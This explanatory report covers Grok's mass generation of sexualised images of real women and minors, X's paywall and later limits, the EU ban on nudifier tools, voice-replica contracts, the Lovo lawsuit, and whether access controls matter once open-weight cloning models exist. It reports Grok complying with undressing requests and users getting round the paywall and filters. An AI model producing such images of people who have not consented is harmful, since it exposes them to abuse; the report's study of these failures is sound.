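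Four groups tried to count the sexualised images Grok generated. The European nonprofit AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh tracked everything Grok's account posted in 24 hours, as Bloomberg reported in *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

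The two largest estimates of how many sexualized images Grok made came later in January. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 of Grok's posts and another to judge whether the images were sexual. They then checked a selection by eye. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results.

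| Who counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | 53% of images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 suggestive or undressed images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children, or 65% |

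The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million differ largely because the researchers counted different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children, and treated anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. AI Forensics' figures imply that about 43% of images showed women in minimal clothing (0.53 × 0.81). Conger and colleagues found a similar share, 41%, with a different method, which makes the lower estimate fairly reliable.

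The Center for Countering Digital Hate also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It found 101 in its sample, so sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. Errors in judging age from a picture could widen that range.

These researchers classified what the pictures showed but not whether anyone had agreed to them, so some images may have shown invented people or users who had uploaded their own photos. On the other hand, the estimate by Conger and colleagues covers only Grok's public posts on X, not images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. Many of the women were plainly unwilling. On 5 January, one wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised picture of herself.

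Tools for undressing people in photos had existed for years, but with far smaller audiences. Heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* reports that Grok produced almost 100 times as many such images as five other platforms combined. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though that total isn't directly comparable to Grok's output because videos take more work than edited photos. Grok users didn't need a specialist site or any skill, and they could make the picture appear in the replies to the victim's own posts.

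### The paywall

Late on 8 January, Grok began showing some users a message that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". The message linked to a subscription costing $395 a year, according to Burgess in *X didn't fix Grok's 'undressing' problem*.

X and xAI did not respond to questions from Conger and colleagues, but the paywall fits Musk's earlier warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On that view, the user is the wrongdoer and the company's task is to identify them. Subscribers had given X their names and payment details, according to Holyrood. X could also introduce a paywall quickly, without deciding which pictures Grok should refuse to make.

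The number of images fell significantly, but a researcher told WIRED that subscribers were making the same kinds of requests and getting the same results, "just fewer than before", according to The Daily Dot. Non-subscribers could also get around the paywall by clicking an "Edit image" button on X or using Grok's separate app and website, according to Kotaku.

Downing Street, the office of the British prime minister, complained that X had merely turned an unlawful use of AI into "a premium service", according to Holyrood. Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, called it "the monetisation of abuse". The charity conceded that charging might slightly reduce the number of images and make users easier to trace, but said traceability offered little comfort when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in conviction. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* argued that X was using the scandal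 to push people towards subscriptions.

Charging for access doesn't always amount to selling harm. ElevenLabs also responded to misuse by requiring payment for voice cloning, and most of its customers probably wanted something legitimate. The critics' case against X is stronger because X could have refused the abusive pictures directly, as it did six days after introducing the paywall.

### Limits on the pictures themselves

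On 14 January, X said it would no longer let anyone, including subscribers, use Grok's account on X to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked editing existing images in this way worldwide, but blocked generating new ones only where they were illegal.

The new rule worked better than the paywall, though not completely. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reported that the app was still undressing real people. Images made in private aren't immediately visible to X's users, but whoever makes one can save it and send it to the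 victim's colleagues.

The rule also restricts honest users. A filter can't easily distinguish a swimwear designer changing the background in a photo of a consenting model from someone harassing a stranger. X had no way to ask the person in the picture whether they had consented, so it had to refuse both requests.

Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia, the United States and France opened investigations, and several countries blocked Grok, at least temporarily, during the outcry, according to LexisNexis. The UK regulator Ofcom began investigating X in January. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case in October.

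### What a card number can't establish

Suppose a man subscribes to X under his real name and asks Grok to show a colleague in her underwear. The paywall lets him through because his card is valid and his identity is correct. His payment doesn't show whether she agreed, and she may not know that the picture exists. On Sora at launch, she would have had to enrol and then give him access. He might have tried to fake her enrolment, but that would have taken more effort than typing a request to Grok.

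The systems also placed the burden on different people. Sora was supposed to keep living people out of other people's videos unless they opted in. On X, anyone who could find a woman's photo could use it with Grok, and she had to discover the result and ask for its removal.

Payment helps with tracing because a card links an account to a name that police can use. X already knew which account had made each public request, but an account can be anonymous. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher quoted by Ostrovsky, favours requiring verified identification on platforms such as Sora, while acknowledging that users would lose some anonymity. But as with the Biden robocall, identification helps only after the harm has happened.

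Charging also puts off casual users, as it does with voice cloning. Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day during the nine days that Conger and colleagues studied. If a paywall had stopped a hypothetical 90% of them, Grok would still have posted 20,000 a day, and the remaining users would be those who wanted the images enough to pay.

A paywall also shuts out harmless users who don't subscribe, such as someone who wants to restore an old family photo. An abuser who pays $395 gets access without having to explain what it's for. Sora's consent system excluded different people, such as those who wanted to make a video with a relative who couldn't or wouldn't enrol.

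### The EU ban on undressing tools

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that create intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, even if the systems' users pay or are vetted. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, added the ban, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led the push for it, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

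The AI Act ban, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers systems that generate realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows the person in sexually explicit activities. Companies may not sell these systems or put them into service, and using them is also banned. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

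The main exception is consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and must apply to the particular image or edit. A box ticked by the user would not meet this standard, because the consent has to come from the person shown. Neither would a general setting like Sora's "everyone" option, since someone who lets strangers use their face hasn't specifically agreed to a sexual video. The wording excludes invented people and unrealistic pictures.

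*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that general-purpose image generators can stay on the market if they have adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Much will depend on what counts as adequate. A filter that caught 98.4% of sexual videos of real people, as Sora's did in OpenAI's tests, would still let through 16,000 of every million such videos. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) says the European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

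Read literally, the EU's ban may not cover many of the Grok images that researchers counted. Grok typically refused to produce nudes but complied with requests for revealing clothes, and a picture of a woman in a bikini does not obviously show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. X's own rule of 14 January covers more kinds of pictures than the ban, but only on Grok's X account, while the ban applies to every product on the EU market.

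A complete ban is easier to justify for sexual images of people who haven't consented than for voice cloning. Some people need a copy of a real voice, and Microsoft's approved-customer scheme and ElevenLabs' manual checks exist because a crude rule would turn them away. Nobody has a comparable need for a nonconsensual sexual image, so refusing every such request is fair to honest users. The harm to them comes from filters that also block medical illustrations, art or swimwear advertising by mistake.

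In the US, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 prohibits publishing intimate images of adults without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. A victim of the Grok trend would have had to find and report each picture to get it removed. The EU instead requires the company to prevent the picture from being made, which would help people who never learn that someone has tried to make one. This requirement is less effective for image models that people have already downloaded and run on their own computers.

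## Licensed voices and faces: contracts, marketplaces and likeness law

The EU's ban on undressing tools recognises consent only when it applies to the particular image. Actors' unions have bargained for a similar principle in paid work. Their contracts call a synthetic version of an identifiable person a digital replica. The actor licenses specified uses of the replica and keeps the rights to all others. The licence is also an access control, because it specifies who may use the replica, whose likeness it is and what it is for. But it binds only the people who sign it, so its value depends on what the law lets the actor do about people who haven't signed.

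### A replica contract, clause by clause

The commercials contract of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has included detailed rules on digital replicas since April 2025. The union and the Joint Policy Committee, which negotiates for advertisers, later drafted a standard consent form called the Digital Replica Rider, according to Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Importance Of Digital Replica Consents Under The SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract* (2026). The producer fills in the three-page form (SAG-AFTRA, 2026) and gives it to the performer to sign.

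The form first covers making the replica. The producer can ask to scan or record the performer, or to build the replica from an existing performance. If another company made that performance, or it fell outside the union contract, the producer has to identify the project. Owning an old recording therefore doesn't give a producer permission to clone the person in it. A separate clause covers replicas made for earlier jobs.

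Permission to make a replica doesn't include permission to use it. To get permission for uses, the producer fills in a table with the agency, the product and a "reasonably specific description" of each use. If the table is blank, the producer may use the replica only for long-established kinds of effects work, such as computer-generated imagery. The performer must sign any later change.

Suppose the table allows a producer to use an actor's replica to change the price she mentions in a toothpaste commercial. The producer would have to ask her again before using the replica to advertise mouthwash. Connor Yeates, whose Synthesia avatar was used to praise a military ruler, had no such table of permitted uses.

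The form doesn't define "reasonably specific", so a producer might write "future toothpaste commercials" and argue that this covers any script about toothpaste. That description would still exclude mouthwash commercials and political ads. Performers can also tick a box to receive a copy of every commercial made with their replica, which helps them notice a use they didn't approve.

Performers can cross out terms or decline to sign. Producers must generally give them 48 hours' notice, with less for performers hired at the last minute, according to the Joint Policy Committee (2025). Two days is enough time to call an agent, but an actor without one may feel pressure to sign to keep the job.

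Advertisers also pay more to use an actor's replica than to hire the actor for a session. According to SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025), generating a performance with a replica costs one and a half times the normal session fee, plus the usual payments for holding and showing the commercial. The advertiser can still save on studios and travel, but not on the performer's pay.

The contract limits how long a company can use a commercial without a new agreement, normally to 24 months. A new commercial made with the replica gets the same period as the original or six months, whichever is longer. When the period for the last commercial ends, the producer must destroy the replica unless the performer consents to its being kept. Until then, the producer must restrict access to it and make reasonable efforts to keep it secure. Companies also can't train AI on performers' data without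 the union's consent.

The rider has no clause for withdrawing consent to a use the performer has already approved. The union got stronger terms from Narrativ, a platform where advertisers license voice replicas for audio commercials. SAG-AFTRA's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* (2024) required Narrativ to get the performer's informed consent for each brand. If a performer ended the licence, Narrativ had to stop using the replica and delete it, along with the recordings used to make it. The addendum was due to expire in March 2025, after which the two sides planned to discuss a renewal.

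Narrativ also had to suspend new uses of replicas during a strike. The union's 2026 film and television contract bars studios from replacing a striking performer with a replica and requires an "articulable business reason" for scanning anyone, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Members ratified it with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported. These rules protect performers other than the one who was copied. An actor could willingly let a studio use a replica during a strike and so weaken everyone else's bargaining position, and a check of individual consent would not prevent this.

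### Celebrity voices and the voice library

ElevenLabs runs two markets for voices, with different degrees of control. In November 2025 it opened the Iconic Marketplace with 28 voices, including those of the actors Michael Caine and Liza Minnelli. A company submits a request for a voice, and ElevenLabs passes the request to the rights holder, who must approve the use and sign terms before anyone generates audio, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices*. Approved uses include documentaries, advertisements, games and audiobooks.

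On an ordinary ElevenLabs account, a customer with a recording can make an instant clone by declaring that they have permission, but in the marketplace they can't access a voice until its owner agrees. Getting approval takes time, but a film company that wants Caine's voice already expects to negotiate.

Buyers and rights holders agree the terms between themselves, so outsiders can't easily tell what a voice earns. The launch figure of 28 is the number of voices, so it doesn't show how many licences have been granted or how many requests the owners have refused.

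The marketplace also sells voices of dead people and fictional characters. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* reports that ElevenLabs recreated figures such as Mark Twain, Thomas Edison and Alan Turing from archival recordings. Edison left recordings, but no recording of Twain's or Turing's voice is known to survive, so a customer who licenses either gets a plausible but invented voice. The robot villain Megatron, listed in ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed*, is a toy company's character. For these voices, a licence shows that a rights holder agreed, but not that the person imitated did.

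The company's Voice Library is meant for many more people. They list verified clones of their voices, and ElevenLabs pays them automatically, according to Sacra's *ElevenLabs risks alienating voice actors and unions*. Automatic payment suits small, frequent uses, because a narrator can't negotiate a contract for every short video. But the narrator gives up much of the control that Caine keeps, and depends more on ElevenLabs to refuse harmful scripts, as stock-avatar actors depend on Synthesia.

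Sacra points out that a listed voice can replace its owner's future recording sessions. It can also replace other people's, because a company that licenses Michael Caine's voice for a documentary doesn't need to hire a less famous narrator. In ElevenLabs' *Announcing partnership with Sir Michael Caine to newly launched Iconic Marketplace*, Caine described the marketplace as "not about replacing voices; it's about amplifying them", which may be true for him but not for other narrators.

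### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

New York voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say they sold recordings without knowing that the buyer made synthetic voices. Their lawsuit against Lovo, one of the cloning services that Consumer Reports tested, shows how far a limited permission can protect someone who never discussed cloning. The account below comes from their complaint, which the judge had to assume was true at this stage (Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*).

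In October 2019 a co-founder of Lovo, using the name "tomlsg", contacted Sage on Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers. When she asked what the recordings were for, he said they were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. She received $400. In May 2020 a Lovo employee anonymously hired Lehrman for $1,200 and promised that the recordings were for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for and got a guarantee that the client would not use the scripts for anything else.

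Lehrman and Sage later heard a podcast about the Hollywood strikes with a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was selling copies of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. It had also played Sage's real and cloned voices side by side in a pitch to investors. Lovo replied to their lawyers that its use of the voices was "fully permissioned" and that sales of the two were negligible.

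In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken let part of the case continue. Lovo argued that the supposed contracts were invalid because they lasted more than a year and lacked a proper signed document. Oetken found that the Fiverr messages could be enough, since they set out the price, the recordings and the limits on use, and that employees who wrote under screen names could bind Lovo. The actors could also sue under consumer protection law and New York's Civil Rights Law, which requires written consent for the commercial use of a person's voice.

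Federal law helped the actors much less. Oetken dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). Copyright in a recording does not extend to a new recording that imitates the speaker's voice. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) notes that Oetken let the actors revise their claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training AI on the recordings.

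The actors may still get little or nothing. Lovo filed for bankruptcy, and Oetken paused the case on 28 May 2026, before a hearing on another attempt by Lovo to have it dismissed. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. Lovo had advertised that it built its software from thousands of voices. If 1,000 of the people behind those voices split the difference equally, each would receive about $227 before legal costs, less than Sage's original fee.

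### Consent given before cloning

Lehrman and Sage were in a relatively strong position because they had asked what the recordings were for and had the answers in writing. "Research purposes only" excludes a commercial voice product whatever the technology, so the promises didn't need to mention cloning. A freelancer who hadn't asked would have had a weaker contract claim, and Lovo could have relied on Fiverr's standard terms, which it cited in court.

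ScotRail changed the disputed voice in its train announcements, but that did not settle what Gayanne Potter's contract with ReadSpeaker had allowed. A broad clause such as "any use in any medium" favours the company because it was written to cover uses nobody had yet imagined. The speaker can reply that people cannot knowingly agree to a technology they have never heard of.

Some speakers have no contract with the cloning company. In August 2024 the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett sued ElevenLabs in Delaware, alleging that it had used their recordings without permission and that two of its stock voices copied theirs. The parties settled, so no court decided whether recording an audiobook for a publisher gives another company any right to the narrator's voice.

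Under a California law in force since January 2025, a contract clause that lets a company use a replica instead of hiring the performer is unenforceable if it doesn't reasonably describe the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. The law applies to new replica performances even if the contract is older. New York and Illinois also require a specific description. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance says a producer who meets the terms of the union's commercials contract will satisfy all three states' laws, so the union's form can also serve as a template for non-union work.

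### Laws that make a licence worth buying

If anyone could legally copy Caine's voice, an advertiser would have little reason to pay him for it. A licence has a market price largely because the law gives people some control over unlicensed copies. That control varies from place to place.

| Place | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | ELVIS Act, a property right in one's voice and likeness | In force since July 2024 |
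| California, New York and Illinois | Rules on replica clauses in performers' contracts | In force |
| United States | NO FAKES Act, a federal right over voice and visual likeness | Stalled in the Senate |
| Denmark | Ban on sharing realistic imitations without consent | Introduced in October 2026; accounts differ on whether it is law |
| United Kingdom | Proposed legal right to one's voice | Campaign and petition |

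Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects everyone, not just performers, and it can apply to makers of cloning tools as well as their customers. But a tool maker is liable only if the tool's main purpose or function is to produce unauthorised copies. An app sold for impersonating celebrities meets that test. A general service such as ElevenLabs would probably have a strong argument that most of its customers have legitimate uses.

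The NO FAKES bill would extend protection to the whole country. According to S&P Global, it would make people and companies liable for distributing unauthorised replicas, and platforms liable for hosting them if they know the person didn't consent. It exempts speech protected by the First Amendment, such as some satire. The bill would keep existing state laws on replicas but override future ones. That would spare companies a growing set of conflicting rules, but stop states from responding if the federal law proved too weak.

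Legislators have put forward four versions of the NO FAKES Act in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The latest passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports. The bill did not pass despite support from Hollywood, record companies and large technology firms.

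Denmark's bill would prevent people from sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without that person's consent. The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026) said in August that Denmark had already passed such a law, but the same newspaper's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) described a proposal that still needed parliament's approval in October. The lawyer Peter Gustav Olson (2026), writing on 7 December in *Denmark’s unique deepfake law*, calls it a law and presents it as a copyright-based tool that individuals can use to have deepfakes taken down under the EU's Digital Services Act. A way to remove copies is more useful to most people than a right to sell them, because most people will never license their faces.

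Campaigners in the UK want something similar. In August 2026 more than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan and Hugh Bonneville, backed an open letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to make the voice a protected legal right. The campaign, Save Our Voices, cites research in which 28% of UK adults believed that a voice-cloning scam had targeted them. That figure measures what people believe, and many can't tell whether a scammer used AI. Scams are also an odd argument for this right, because fraud is already illegal and a fraudster who ignores that law will ignore a licensing requirement too. The right would be more useful against a publisher or advertiser with a known address and money to lose.

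### Finding copies on YouTube

Neither a contract nor a law helps performers who don't know that a copy exists. Lehrman and Sage found theirs by chance. YouTube's likeness detection searches for copies systematically. Creators enrol by submitting identification and a video of their face, which YouTube compares with new uploads. They can then review the likely matches and ask YouTube to remove any fakes.

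In September 2026 YouTube added voice matching to make these results more accurate, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026). A rough calculation, using invented figures for face matching, shows why a second signal helps. Suppose YouTube compared 10 million uploads a day with one creator's face and wrongly matched one in a million. The creator would get 10 false alerts a day. If YouTube also required a voice match, and 0.45% of wrong voices passed, as in PatientDesk's test, the creator would get one false alert about every 22 days. This assumes the two checks are independent, which they may not be.

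Requiring both a voice match and a face match would also miss more fakes. There would be no face match if the creator's cloned voice played over someone else's face or a still picture of a sunset. YouTube could instead accept a strong match on either signal, which would catch more fakes but send creators more false alerts.

Even a perfect match to a performer's face or voice doesn't show that a video is unauthorised. A toothpaste commercial made under SAG-AFTRA's rider would match the actor as well as a fraudulent one. For now, the performer or an agent usually has to compare the video with the licence. A public register of licences could allow software to make the comparison, but it would also reveal performers' business deals.

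Detection on a platform works only after a fake has been posted, and only on that platform. It can get a fake endorsement taken down before most people have seen it. The actor Adam Coy would have welcomed this kind of quick removal when his avatar was used to predict disasters. But platform detection can't find a cloned voice in a phone call or a private message. Creators also have to give YouTube biometric data to be protected, which gives those most worried about how companies use their faces a reason not to enrol.

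### Famous people, union members and everyone else

Celebrities get the most from licensing. Caine can refuse a request, set a price and pay a lawyer to pursue anyone who copies his voice without asking. OpenAI responded to complaints from Bryan Cranston and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate within weeks, although these complainants also had the support of a union or a well-known institution.

Collective bargaining gives union performers who aren't famous some of the same control. A little-known actor in a toothpaste commercial gets the same form and minimum pay for a replica as a star. This may be the best evidence that licensing can work for ordinary performers, but union agreements don't cover a freelancer on Fiverr.

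The courts haven't limited protection to the famous. Oetken rejected Lovo's argument that Lehrman and Sage's trademark claims should be dismissed because the two actors weren't celebrities, though he dismissed the claims on other grounds. The greater obstacle is the cost of suing. Nobody would spend $50,000 on a lawsuit over a $1,200 recording, which helps explain why Lehrman and Sage asked to represent a class of voice actors. Laws with fixed minimum damages, or a free and fast removal procedure, would help people in their position more than a broader right that they can't afford to enforce.

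Private people have the least use for a licence because anyone seldom wants to buy their voice or face. The person most likely to want a schoolteacher's voice is a fraudster targeting her parents or a pupil making fun of her. A right to have content removed would help with the pupil's video but not with the fraudster's phone call, which only a speaker check at the cloning company might have prevented.

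## Open-weight models: what access controls achieve when the capability can be downloaded

A speaker check at a cloning company doesn't affect a fraudster who runs cloning software on their own computer. Open-weight models make this possible because their developers publish the files for anyone to download and run. The developers can't then demand a consent recording, block a politician's voice or close an account. The value of the controls at companies such as ElevenLabs and Microsoft therefore depends partly on how good the downloadable models are and how many of the people those companies refuse would bother to use one.

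### How close downloadable models have come

Laboratories at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest trained VoxCPM2 on more than 2 million hours of speech in 30 languages, and published it under a licence that allows commercial use. It runs on a consumer graphics card and generates speech faster than real time. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) gives software-generated scores for how closely clones matched the real speaker, with 100 as a perfect match. In English, VoxCPM2 scored 85.4 and ElevenLabs 61.3. VoxCPM2 also beat ElevenLabs in the other 23 languages tested.

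These are the developers' own figures, and similarity scores computed by software don't reliably predict how similar voices sound to people. In the team's listening test, 50 people rated how closely the output of five open models resembled the speaker, on a five-point scale. All five models averaged between 4.65 and 4.74. LongCat-AudioDiT was rated lowest, although it had the highest software score of any open model in the team's main comparison. The listening test included no commercial service.

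Other listening tests suggest that commercial systems still have a modest lead. In Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they judged whether a clip was real or fake. They recognised 61.3% of fakes from commercial services and 65.9% of fakes from the type of model that dominates open-source releases. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, where people choose the more natural of two clips, the best open model was rated 1,117 in June 2026. The leader, which Alibaba sells through an API, was rated 1,219 (Artificial Analysis, *Fun-Realtime-TTS*, 2026). By the standard formula for such ratings, listeners would prefer the open model in about 36% of direct comparisons. Listeners voted on how natural the speech sounded, not how closely it resembled a particular person.

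*Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that annotators preferred voice clones from Voxtral, a model with a downloadable version, to those from ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons. Voxtral's developers ran the test, and it doesn't establish that the downloadable version includes the cloning feature.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested voice-cloning models they had not built. Three listeners heard a real recording from a meeting and a clone saying the same words, and had to pick the real one. They picked the clone from Qwen3-TTS, Alibaba's open model, in 27% to 36% of rounds, depending on how the researchers supplied the reference voice. They picked clones from three other open systems in at most 9% of rounds. They would have picked a perfect clone half the time. But someone who answers a scam call has no real recording to compare with the voice, so even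 a clone that does badly in this test might fool them.

Convincing cloned speech can still sound like the wrong person. In *VIPBench* (2026), listeners judged a clone and a real recording of the same public figure to be different people in 41% of responses. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an earlier study of a commercial system in which this happened only about 20% of the time. The results vary with the system and the test, and neither study tested frightened relatives listening over the phone.

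The VoxCPM team's figures also show roughly how far open models lag behind closed ones. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described its closed model Seed-TTS in 2024. Among the open models in the comparison, only LongCat-AudioDiT, from 2026, beat its similarity scores in both English and Chinese, a lag of up to about two years. The lag was shorter for intelligibility, since the open model F5-TTS, published by 2025, made fewer word errors in English than Seed-TTS. For general-purpose AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of open ones, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a cycle in which open models quickly catch up after each closed release. OpenAI's Voice Engine has no comparable public scores, so nobody can date its open equivalent in the same way.

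### VibeVoice and VALL-E

Microsoft has both withheld and published voice-cloning models. In January 2023 its researchers described VALL-E, which could copy a voice from three seconds of speech, and warned that people could use it for impersonation. Microsoft did not release VALL-E or its successor, VALL-E 2, which its developers described in 2024 as matching human speech.

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a research model that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers and imitate a speaker from a recording. Eleven days later the company removed the code. Microsoft says on the *VibeVoice* project page that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but it gave no examples, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem was fraud, celebrity impersonation or something milder.

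The release conflicted with Microsoft's rules for its commercial voice cloning, which it sold only to organisations that had an account team and an approved use. Someone Microsoft would have refused as a customer could download a cloning model from its own researchers.

The withdrawal was partial. Other developers kept copies of the code, and in May 2026 Microsoft's page still linked to the files for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Researchers kept using VibeVoice as a benchmark. *MOSS-TTSD* (2026), published six months after the withdrawal, includes results for that model and a larger 7-billion-parameter version. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) included the smaller model in July. By then users had little reason to look for VibeVoice, because MOSS-TTSD, a rival open model, had scored higher than both versions on voice similarity.

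In December 2025 Microsoft published a smaller, real-time VibeVoice model with built-in voices, and it has since added more. It said it supplied the voices in an embedded format partly "to mitigate deepfake risks", and told users who wanted a different voice to contact the team. The restriction resembles OpenAI's limit to preset voices, but it is weaker because the model runs on the user's computer, where Microsoft can't prevent anyone from modifying it.

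Microsoft withheld VALL-E and could still release it later, whereas it could not recall VibeVoice once it was released. But withholding VALL-E's files did not keep the capability private for long. Microsoft published the method, and the VoxCPM team lists VALL-E among the early models that later research built on.

### A simple model of harm prevented

The effect of access controls on misuse depends on three shares:

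$$\text{harm prevented}=c\times b\times n$$

Here *c* is the share of misuse that would run through controlled services, *b* is the share of that misuse the controls block, and *n* is the share of blocked users who do not switch to another tool. All figures in this table are invented.

| Case | *c* | *b* | *n* | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most blocked users switch | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 11% |
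| Most switch, but the check is nearly perfect | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 12% |
| Most blocked users give up | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Most give up, but the check is poor | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% |
| Most give up, but few used controlled services | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14% |

If most blocked users switch to an open-weight model, a company gains almost nothing by improving a check that already works 90% of the time. A mediocre check prevents twice as much harm if most of the people it blocks give up instead.

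Switching also distorts the evidence. In the first case, controlled services would block 54 of 100 attempts at misuse, and about 11 of those 54 would end there. The remaining 89 of the 100 would go ahead, only 6 of them through a controlled service. Investigators who traced all 89 might conclude that controlled services had never mattered, even though 60 of the 100 people had tried one first.

The formula treats every incident as equally harmful, which is unrealistic. Suppose 90 opportunists would each steal $1,000 and 10 professionals would each steal $50,000. If controls stopped 80% of the opportunists and none of the professionals, they would prevent 72% of the incidents but only 12% of the losses.

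### The tools and the offenders

Nobody has published figures on the software used in a representative sample of voice-cloning scams, so *c* is unknown. The best-known traced cases, such as the Biden robocall, involved hosted services, but these are easier to trace because the company has account records and may have watermarked the audio. Someone who runs an open model at home leaves no customer record. *TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that protection attached to the audio also fails once someone has the model, since they can generate new speech without a watermark. Traced cases therefore probably overstate the role of controlled services.

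The share that controls block, *b*, varies widely. PatientDesk's speaker check rejected more than 99% of ordinary impostors in the company's test, while Consumer Reports easily cloned a voice with four of the six services it tried.

The evidence about *n*, the share who give up, is only indirect. Some offenders have the resources to switch. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. An organisation of that size could easily find someone to run an open model. Offenders can also hire the skill they lack, as Steve Kramer did when he got the Biden recording made for $150. One technically able person can put an open model behind a simple website so that others can use it without installing anything.

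Grok is the best evidence that convenience matters, since sexualised images of real people multiplied once users no longer needed a specialist tool to make them. This suggests that a control would stop some casual abusers for good, though how many is unclear, and people who harass strangers online may behave differently from people who steal money.

For better evidence, police could record which voice software they find on seized computers, and cloning companies could report how often banned customers' projects later appeared with audio from another tool. Even a few hundred well-documented cases would narrow the range for *c* and *n*.

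### What the official fraud figures count

National fraud losses are weak evidence about voice cloning, though campaigners and companies often cite them when they discuss it. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. More than 1 million of these reports concerned imposter scams, which cost victims $3.5 billion. The agency didn't mention AI or identify the tools that scammers used when it announced these figures.

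Much of this fraud doesn't require cloning anyone's voice. People reported losing nearly $1 billion to scammers posing as businesses and about $920 million to those posing as government agencies, according to the FTC. Together these make up more than half of imposter losses. A caller who claims to work in a bank's security department only needs to sound professional, because the victim has never heard the real employee.

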